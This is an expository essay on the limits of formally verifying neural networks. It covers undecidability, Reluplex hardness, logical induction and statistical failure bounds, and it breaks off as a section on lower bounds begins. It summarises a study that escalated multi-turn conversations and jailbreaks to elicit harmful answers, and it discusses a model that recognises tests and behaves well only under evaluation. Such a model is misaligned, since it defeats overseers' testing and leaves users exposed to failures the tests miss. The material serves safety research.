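# Heuristic arguments and probabilistic verification where proofs about neural networks are out of reach

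## What the hardness results rule out and what they leave open

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, instead of testing it on some of them. The method suits neural networks poorly because a training procedure sets a network's many adjustable numbers, called weights, through repeated small corrections on examples. No engineer chose the weights for a reason, so there are no design decisions for a proof to follow. Some researchers have therefore turned to guarantees weaker than proof: statistical bounds from test runs, estimates of the probability of very rare outputs, and heuristic arguments, which change a numerical estimate without proving it.

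The case for accepting less than a proof usually starts from a few theorems about what algorithms cannot do, or cannot do efficiently. These theorems are correct, but they rule out less than their reputation suggests.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, given any program and any input, whether the program stops or runs forever. No algorithm does this correctly for every pair. The result goes back to a paper Alan Turing published in 1937. The usual argument is by contradiction. If some procedure always gave the right answer, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

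In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly every question about program behaviour. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. For example, a perfect test for whether a program ever prints a certain forbidden string would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts on a given input, we could write a new program that silently runs the original on that input and then prints the string. The new program prints the string exactly if the original halts.

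Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that a judge function, a program that labels each output acceptable or not, already exists, and they conclude that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether all its outputs would pass. They rightly call "arbitrary" the key word. Both theorems concern a single method that must work for all programs, so neither rules out a proof about a particular program. For example, the T2 Temporal Prover can automatically prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. Programmers can also write in restricted languages that make a property easy to check, supply a proof along with the code, or accept a checker that sometimes rejects good programs but never passes a bad one. A time limit also removes the difficulty, because running a program for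 a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding the analysis by running the judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, every output of the combined system passes the judge's check by construction. This requires an extra computation on every run and makes the system somewhat less useful, and the hard part becomes writing the judge.

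Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Some of these statements are about the behaviour of particular programs. This limit does not apply to a network with finitely many possible inputs, because a complete table of its inputs and outputs would be a proof.

### A fixed network is decidable, at a price

An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues observe that one could in principle try them all. Verification is therefore decidable, and the barrier is the amount of computation it requires.

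Exhaustive checking would take an enormous amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), a language model has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of a thousand tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest a practical limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, whereas a machine with one megabit of memory has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

A network's structure allows a better method than crude enumeration. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. If we fix which side of zero each ReLU's input lies on, the whole network becomes linear, and standard algorithms can quickly determine whether any input in that case leads to a specified output. However, a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such cases.

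Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no general method is likely to avoid this kind of growth, because it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that meets given linear conditions and leads to an output that meets others. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the output conditions describe a failure, running the network once on a failing input is enough to show that it is unsafe. Certifying the network safe requires showing that no such input exists, and nobody has shown that there is always a short proof of that.

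The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. The network has one input per variable, set to 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with terms a, b and c, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the value from rising above 1 when two or three terms are true. The network's output is the sum of these values over all m clauses, and it can equal m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output can equal m would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

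However, a network accepts any real number as input, and the encoding works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to force every input close to one of those values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this circuit fails because an input of 2ε passes its test, although the circuit is meant to allow only a small margin ε. Their replacement, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, which makes the reduction work. They also fixed a gap in the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had assumed that if a suitable input exists, one exists that can be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange guess which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on and solve the remaining linear problem, which gives the missing bound on the length of the network's input.

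Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). The problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, because the time needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting every one could have meant 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They still proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far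 enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Large language models have millions of non-linear units, and Sälzer and Lange remark that every known exact algorithm scales poorly to large networks.

### When unbounded computation brings undecidability back

The discussion so far assumed a computation of fixed length. A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end-of-text token, which may never come, so developers cut generation off after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues point out that the problem returns when the model runs as an agent, acting, taking in the result and acting again in an outer loop for as long as the task lasts. The limit on generation does not stop this outer loop, but a global step counter does, and it makes the system's properties decidable again. Any machine with finite memory is decidable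 even without a counter, since it must eventually halt or repeat a state, but there are too many states for this to help in practice.

A similar result holds for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) collects proofs that, under certain idealisations, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. One proof assumes unlimited numerical precision and an attention rule that selects only the highest-scoring positions. Another lets the model write out intermediate reasoning of any length. Rice's theorem then applies to these idealised models. A deployed model has fixed precision and a finite context, so the barrier is again the amount of computation required.

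Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a step limit achieves too little. A certificate for one halting machine covers only that machine, and a system that rewrites its own code becomes a different machine. He accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case. He then proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system's next self-modification will preserve a safety property. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied to "preserves safety" instead of "is safe".

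But this result only rules out an algorithm that works for all self-modifying systems, just as the earlier one ruled out an algorithm for all programs, so the same reply applies. A developer who verifies each new version before running it, or accepts only changes that come with a checkable proof, doesn't need an algorithm that handles arbitrary modifications. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of proof-carrying code and considers it a sacrifice, because the system can no longer modify itself arbitrarily. That seems right, but a developer could choose to accept that restriction.

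### Single runs and averages

Even when a question is decidable, the quickest way to answer it may be to carry out the computation. Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by going through the steps. If a network's run on a given input is irreducible, nobody can predict that output from the weights with much less computation than the run takes.

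Questions about safety, however, usually concern many runs at once, and there can be a shortcut to an average even when there is none to the individual results. A block cipher with a fixed key is an example. It scrambles strings of, say, 128 bits through a series of rounds, and nobody knows how to get the result for a given string without working through them. But because each round is reversible, the cipher as a whole only rearranges the 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so exactly half of the outputs start with a 1. We therefore know the average value of the first output bit without encrypting any strings.

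The cipher example shows only that such shortcuts are possible. The cipher's designers made it reversible, but training does not guarantee any such property in a network. Counting failing inputs exactly is in general at least as hard as finding one, and a programmer can deliberately obfuscate a program so that its structure doesn't help an analyst. It is an open question whether the averages that matter for trained networks have shortcuts, and irreducibility does not settle it either way.

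An average also depends on the input distribution, which is the assumed probability distribution of a model's inputs. The failure probability is the chance that an input from that distribution, together with any randomness in the model, leads to a specified bad output, so it is defined only for a given distribution. Suppose that a particular ten-word phrase makes a model misbehave. The failure probability may be practically zero under ordinary requests and close to one under requests from a person who has learned the phrase.

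Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for testing and those met in deployment. A proof that covers all inputs holds under any shift, but a failure probability measured in testing remains informative only if the shift is mild. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure probability rises by at most a factor of k. When an attacker deliberately sends a rare phrase that triggers a failure, k is so large that this bound is useless.

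### A claimed three-way impossibility

Agarwal's preprint, from March 2026, tries to combine the obstacles into one theorem about certifying AI systems. It assumes an alignment score between 0 and 1 for every system, and a verifier that either certifies a system or does not. Three properties are at issue:

- Soundness: every certified system scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance.
- Generality: every system with such a score receives the certificate, and the certificate covers the full, unbounded space of inputs.
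- Tractability: the verifier finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but not all three, and describes what is possible when each is relaxed. Without tractability, exact solvers such as Reluplex can provide sound and general verification of linear specifications, but they can take exponential time in the worst case. Without generality, a verifier can quickly produce a sound certificate for a bounded set of inputs, which then has to match the conditions of deployment. Without soundness, statistical testing on n independent inputs can still show that the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − α. Agarwal insists that nobody should present this statistical result as a certificate.

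This is a useful summary of the options, but the theorem as written has serious problems. It requires alignment to be a semantic property, meaning one that depends only on the function a network computes, and also to differ between two networks that compute the same function. No property can meet both conditions. Most of the evidence for the second condition concerns models that agree on their training data but differ on other inputs, whereas networks that compute the same function agree on every input, including under any distribution shift. The argument that soundness and tractability exclude generality also does not depend on the time limit. If it worked, it would rule out sound and general verification at any speed, yet Agarwal says elsewhere that exact solvers are both sound and general.

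Agarwal notes that verification remains hard over bounded domains, and the construction by Katz and colleagues already confines every input to the range from 0 to 1. The preprint's polynomial-time result for bounded inputs assumes a fixed network size, which leaves open how running time grows with that size. Verification would become tractable if the set of inputs were small enough to enumerate, or under the cap on ReLUs that Sälzer and Lange identified.

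The argument against verifiers that are both general and fast has another gap. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and that two networks may agree on all of these and differ elsewhere. This is a good argument against black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the weights or internal activations, and two networks of the same design that behave differently anywhere must have different weights. A white-box verifier can read every weight in polynomial time, so it doesn't lack evidence. It must still draw the right conclusion from the weights, and the NP-hardness result applies to that step.

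### What can give way

Exact verification requires certainty, coverage of all inputs, an exact answer and a proof. When meeting all four requirements is infeasible, any of them can be given up, and the resulting guarantees differ considerably depending on which are dropped. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| What gives way | How the guarantee reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "No permitted input leads to the bad output." |
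| Certainty | "With 95% confidence, the failure probability under this input distribution is below one in a thousand." |
| Coverage of all inputs | "No input in this region leads to the bad output; about other inputs we claim nothing." |
| Exactness | "The failure probability under this input distribution is provably at most 1%, and may be far lower." |
| Proof itself | "Our best estimate of the failure probability under this input distribution is one in a billion, and a further argument could change it." |

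## Predicting whether most programs halt

Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that decides halting correctly for every program, but not one that succeeds on nearly all of them. To make "nearly all" precise, mathematicians fix a programming system and let Pₙ be the set of programs of size n. A set B of programs has asymptotic probability one if the fraction |B ∩ Pₙ| / |Pₙ| approaches 1 as n grows. This fraction is the probability that a program drawn uniformly at random from Pₙ belongs to B.

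### Machines that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that a fast procedure of this kind exists for one common type of Turing machine. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The tape has a left end but no right end, and the head starts on the leftmost cell with every cell at 0. The machine has n states and a separate halt state. Its program has one instruction for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction specifies a new state, which can be the halt state, a symbol to write, and a move to the left or right. This makes 2n instructions with 4(n + 1) options each, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs. If the head moves left from the leftmost cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count this as halting, because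 the machine has not reached the halt state.

Their procedure runs the program for at most n steps and checks whether it halts or falls off the tape before entering any state a second time. If it does either, the answer is clear. If a state repeats first, the procedure gives no answer. The procedure is therefore never wrong, and what remains is to prove that it almost always gives an answer.

The proof first shows that a large machine rarely repeats a state early on. After k steps without a repetition, the machine has been in k + 1 states. The next instruction leads to one of n + 1 equally likely targets, and n − k of these are new states or the halt state. The chance of avoiding a repetition on that step is therefore (n − k)/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows while k stays fixed. With a million states, for example, the chance of any repetition in the first 100 steps is about 0.5%.

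The second step is that the head moves at random for as long as the states are new. The computation so far has not depended on the instructions for a new state, so among all programs that share the same history up to this point, exactly half move left and half move right. The head therefore performs a random walk. George Pólya showed in 1921 that such a walk eventually steps off the left end of the tape with probability one. In half of all programs, the head falls off on the first step. About 8% of random walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and about 0.8% after 10,000.

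To reach any desired success rate, we first choose k large enough that nearly all walks fall off within k steps, and then choose n large enough that few programs repeat a state within k steps.

Hamkins and Miasnikov show that the procedure succeeds because almost every program falls off the tape and almost none halts. Always answering "does not halt", without examining the program, would also be right with asymptotic probability one, although it would sometimes be wrong. If falling off counted as halting, always answering "halts" would do equally well. The same method settles other undecidable questions for almost all programs, such as whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs.

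If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head has no edge to fall off, so the argument fails. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov could decide only a smaller set, the programs in which no instruction leads to the halt state. Their share of all programs is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) still described it as an open question whether halting on two-way tapes can be decided with asymptotic probability one.

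### Programs that have already run for a long time

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), asked what we can conclude when a program has run for a long time without stopping. They first observed that if an N-bit program halts, a program at most c bits longer can run it, count the steps and print the count, where c is a small constant that depends on the machine. Every stopping time of an N-bit program therefore has a description of at most N + c bits.

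Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own binary digits, because there are too few short descriptions. Calude and Stay call a time with m binary digits algorithmically random if its shortest description saves at most about log₂ m bits. If an N-bit program stops, the program itself can be used to describe its stopping time in at most N + c bits, where c is a constant. Any time after 2^(2N+2c+1) has more than twice that many digits, so a program still running then cannot stop at an algorithmically random time. Only about one in m of the times with m digits is not random, so possible stopping times become rarer as m grows. If the program has run for T steps, where T exceeds both 2^(2N+2c+1) and 2^(2+5·2ᵏ), the density of possible stopping times is below 2⁻ᵏ.

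The program would have to run for more than 2⁵¹²² steps to bring the density below one in a thousand. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. On one natural machine, a program of 3,484 bits runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true, and the threshold for that program is above 2⁶⁹⁶⁹ steps. Calude and Stay call such computations hopeless to carry out.

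But the bound has a more basic problem, which is that a density of times is not a probability of halting. A program stops at most once, so the fraction of the first T times at which it stops is at most 1/T, even if it is certain to halt. To get a probability, Calude and Stay postulate a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, they can then compute a time after which the chance of halting is below 2⁻ᵏ, because the total probability of all later times is smaller than that. This postulate already contains most of the conclusion. They defend it by pointing out that long times are rare under every computable distribution. That is true, but it does not show that the actual running times of programs behave like samples from such a distribution.

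Bienvenu and colleagues ask how long we must wait until at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the halting programs with up to n bits are still running. They assume an optimal programming system, meaning that whatever another system can print with a program of some length, this system can print with a program at most a constant number of bits longer. The answer is roughly BB(k), with logarithmic corrections to k, where the busy beaver function BB(k) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. Most halting programs stop quickly compared with the slowest ones. But BB eventually exceeds every computable function, so no algorithm can compute, for every k, a waiting time long enough to reduce the missed fraction to 2⁻ᵏ.

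### How the encoding changes the answer

Hamkins and Miasnikov admit they find it unsatisfactory that a theorem about computability depends on the type of tape. As a more familiar example, they note that if every string of characters counts as a C++ program, almost all programs contain syntax errors and do nothing.

Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005), worked out this effect for BF, a minimal programming language with eight characters. Its only syntax rule is that brackets must match. Of the 64 strings of two characters, 37 are valid programs. For large n, the valid share of strings of length n is at most a constant times 1/√n. If invalid strings count as programs that never halt, a procedure that answers "does not halt" whenever the brackets don't match therefore has an error rate that tends to zero as n grows.

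The result reverses if we number only the valid programs. Köhler and colleagues show that this encoding is dense, meaning that for every program, the programs that behave identically to it make up at least a fixed positive fraction of all programs of any sufficiently large size. In BF, we can put any loop in front of a program without changing what it does, because the first memory cell starts at zero and the machine skips the loop. For a five-character program, this alone makes at least one in every 8⁷ (about two million) valid programs equivalent to it, at any given length of seven characters or more.

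For every dense encoding there is a constant ε > 0 such that any procedure that always gives an answer is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases at infinitely many sizes. The proof resembles Turing's. Suppose a procedure predicts what fraction of cases of a given size will halt. We can write a program that computes this prediction, runs all the cases of that size except copies of itself, and halts once nearly the predicted number of them have halted. If it halts, all its copies halt too, and because the encoding is dense, they add enough cases to make the prediction too low. If it never halts, the prediction was too high. A procedure that was right about nearly all cases would also predict the fraction accurately, so no such procedure exists.

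Bienvenu and colleagues obtain similar limits for optimal systems by counting bits. Let Hₙ be the number of halting programs with at most n bits. If we know Hₙ, we can run all these programs in parallel until Hₙ of them have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. We can then pick a string that none of them printed. A description of Hₙ much shorter than n bits would therefore give us a program of fewer than n bits that prints this string, which is a contradiction. A procedure that was wrong on only a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of programs would give us Hₙ to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and roughly n − d further bits would specify it exactly. This is possible only if d stays below some constant, so the error rate cannot approach zero.

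The same limit applies to procedures that use random numbers. For any ε, some procedure has an error rate of at most ε at infinitely many program lengths, though not necessarily at all of them. But it must use a close estimate of the highest halting fraction that keeps recurring as programs get longer, and nobody can compute that in general. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in an optimal system the halting fraction never settles to a limit, so "the probability that a long random program halts" has no single value.

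A high success rate may therefore mainly reflect how much of an encoding consists of junk. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu settled halting for all programs of up to 84 bits on a particular machine by running each for at most 100 instructions and proving that the remaining ones never stop. Köhler and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of these programs contain no halt instruction. Hard cases can also be made as rare as we like. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that, for any set of numbers, we can construct an equally hard set with any chosen density by spreading out the informative members and filling the gaps with a regular pattern.

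People who want to know whether a program halts have usually written it for a purpose, not drawn it at random. A useful Turing machine program typically repeats states, because that is how it loops. The procedure for one-way tapes gives no answer when a program repeats a state before it halts or its head falls off the tape. The procedure could therefore succeed on 99.99% of random programs and still be useless for nearly every program anyone cares about.

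### Logical induction

Another approach is to give each claim its own probability and revise it as reasoning proceeds. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this for mathematical claims, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every theorem must therefore have probability one from the start, even if nobody has proved it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction*. It applies to every sentence in a formal language such as arithmetic, including sentences of the form "program p halts".

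"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover may add to its list of proven sentences. A trader is a program that computes a set of buy and sell orders each day, in time polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

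For example, suppose the price of a provable sentence stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share every day. Once the proof appears, each further purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the gains are unlimited. A logical inductor's price for every provable sentence must therefore approach $1. Its prices also cannot swing back and forth forever, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

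Many sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, the market would price only provability. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, but they are worth at least $10 under every allowed assignment. Because traders can profit from such inconsistencies, the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution.

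Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so there are always prices at which the combined trader buys and sells essentially nothing. The algorithm posts those prices.

If an efficient method generates an endless sequence of programs that all halt, the market's probabilities that they halt approach one along the sequence, often long before there is enough computing power to run the programs to the end. If the programs never halt, the market at least comes to assign a low probability to their halting within a very long time. When no efficient method can find a pattern in which claims of a sequence are true, the probabilities approach the frequency of true claims, such as 10% for the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

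All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. The definition rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite amount of mispricing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, so the prices could be nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that its convergence bounds are poor.

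No algorithm can compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the sentence stays within that margin of its limit. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. If a program halts, the limiting price of "this program halts" is 1, because running the program provides a proof. If it never halts, the limit is below 1, provided that the theorem prover proves only true statements. We could therefore run the program while using the algorithm to track the price with ever smaller margins. Either the program would halt, or the margins would eventually exclude a limit of 1 and show that it never will. So if a logical inductor on a particular day gives a program a 1% probability of halting, the theory does not guarantee that this figure is near its eventual value.

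## Bounding how often a network fails

Ordinary testing, unlike logical induction, gives guarantees after a known amount of work. We run the network on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, count the failures, and calculate a bound on the failure probability. This works for a model of any size, but the bound has a small chance of being wrong. We can also derive bounds from the weights by proving that whole regions of inputs are safe or unsafe. These bounds are certain, but so far researchers have obtained them only for small networks.

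### What clean runs show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on an input from the distribution, and we run it on n independent inputs. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below d whenever p exceeds 1 − d^(1/n). If we see no failures and report that p is at most 1 − d^(1/n), we are wrong only if an event with probability below d has happened. Statisticians say that the bound has confidence 1 − d.

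When n is large, the bound is just under ln(1/d)/n. For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so n clean runs bound the failure probability at about 3/n. The bound is 1% after three hundred clean runs and one in a million after about three million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many runs, whereas lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

A network with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use will still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses would lead to at most one failure on average, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce this number by drawing mostly on inputs where failures are common and then reweighting the results, but only if testers know roughly where those inputs are.

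The calculation also assumes independent runs of an unchanged model. Suppose testers collect three million runs by sampling a thousand answers to each of 3,000 prompts. A model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass this test 74% of the time, although its failure probability is a hundred times the claimed bound. Developers who fix a failure and resume testing can count only the runs of the final version. They also cannot repeat the whole test until one batch has no failures, because every repetition is another chance to pass by luck.

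### Runs that include failures

If some runs fail, researchers usually use an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Let X be the number of failures in n runs. The probability that X = k is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. After x failures, the lower end of the interval is the value of p at which P(X ≥ x) = α/2, and the upper end is the value at which P(X ≤ x) = α/2. The interval contains the true failure probability with at least 1 − α confidence. With no failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval allows for errors in both directions.

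Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the Clopper-Pearson interval to conversations with six language models, and Wang and colleagues presented the results at a machine learning conference, ICLR, in 2026. They started from 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons or similar dangers and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, from which the researchers kept about 100. They then defined four probability distributions over conversations made of these questions:

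- The questions come in random order, and each has a 20% chance of starting with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to weaken the model's refusals.
- Each question is similar in meaning to the one before.
- Each question is similar to the one before, and the last is also close to the harmful request.
- The questions tend to move closer to the harmful request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

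Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each combination of request and distribution. They used GPT-4o as the catastrophe detector, a program that labels each output catastrophic or not, and counted a conversation as a failure if any response revealed the information sought in the harmful request. They reported the median lower and upper ends of the intervals across requests. Because each interval is based on 50 conversations, we can calculate the number of failures from it.

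| Failures in 50 conversations | 95% interval | A case with this median interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 7.1% | Nova Premier, cybercrime, random order |
| 1 | 0.1% to 10.6% | Claude Sonnet 4, chemical and biological, all four distributions |
| 35 | 55.4% to 82.1% | Mistral Large, chemical and biological, random order |

The highest interval was 72.1% to 93.5%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime questions in random order. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model with such a high failure rate is unsafe, but not that any model is safe, because a model that fails in none of them could still fail in one of every 14 conversations.

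The number of possible conversations does not affect these intervals. A hundred questions can form up to ten billion sequences of five, and 50 random sequences are as informative about ten billion as about ten thousand. This method therefore has an advantage over a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks, which only measures failures on that list. Wang and colleagues also sent each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower end of the interval exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. It exceeded the rate for fixed conversations of five questions by that much in only 22 cases. Most of the extra risk therefore seems to come from holding a conversation, not from sampling a larger set of conversations.

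Wang and colleagues call their method certification, but Agarwal rejects this use of the word. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so about 80 of the 1,632 intervals (six models × 68 requests × four distributions) could miss the true value even if everything works as intended. Each interval bounds how often GPT-4o labels a conversation catastrophic, which may differ from how often conversations actually are catastrophic. The conversations come from an artificial distribution, so real users may cause fewer failures and a skilled attacker may cause many more.

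### When use differs from testing

Such a distribution shift multiplies the failure probability by at most k, the largest ratio of an input's probability in deployment to its probability in testing. To get the failure probability, we multiply each input's probability by the chance that the model fails on it and add up the results, and the shift increases each term by at most a factor of k. After n clean runs, the bound for deployment is about k·ln(1/d)/n. If k is 10, testers need 30 million clean runs instead of three million for a bound of one in a million. We cannot improve on the factor k without knowing where the failures are, because all of them might lie on the inputs with the largest ratio.

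For long inputs, k can be enormous even if the distributions look alike. Suppose that each token of some thousand-token prompt is 1% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the tokens before it. The whole prompt is then 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. We can sometimes avoid this problem by setting aside the inputs with extreme ratios. If these inputs have a total probability of η in deployment and the ratio is at most k for all other inputs, the failure probability in deployment is at most k times the failure probability in testing, plus η. This bound is never lower than η, so it can't show that the failure probability is below η.

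Testers rarely know k. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A model that can recognise tests breaks the assumption behind the bound. Suppose a model behaves well on every input that looks like a test but may fail on those that look genuine. If one test input in 10,000 looks genuine, and all inputs in deployment do, then k is at least 10,000. Only about 300 of the three million clean runs are evidence about deployment, so the bound is 1% at best. If no test input looks genuine, k is infinite and no number of clean runs supports any bound. This can happen without deliberate deception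 if training has tied the model's good behaviour to some feature of tests that is absent in real use.

### Why testing cannot support one-in-a-billion claims

Engineers of safety-critical software faced these limits long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini quote a common requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

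In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average about once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

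A program becomes more reliable as programmers remove its bugs, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend from an earlier experiment's data to see whether the target could be reached sooner. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities. They assumed a system that handles ten inputs per second, which must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet the target. According to the fitted line, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take some 340,000 years of testing to appear. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

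Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. A confidence level describes how often a procedure errs, not how likely a particular program is to fail. Calculating that likelihood requires a prior belief about the failure rate. They show that for an observer who starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. The chance is even when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

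A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In another of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only a thousand, must essentially hold that belief before testing starts. A good track record cannot justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and we began with no view of its merits, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

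Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when tests run much faster than real use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the test that would otherwise last over a million years takes about 16 months. This only partly helps with language models. A developer can run many copies in parallel, but users do too, and the number of tests without a failure must still exceed the number of uses. Any stronger claim requires a further assumption, for example that the rarest failures continue a trend visible in more common ones.

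### Certain lower bounds for language models

Unlike flight software, a language model computes the probability of every token it might produce next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this to study single prompts, where the only randomness comes from the model's sampling of tokens.

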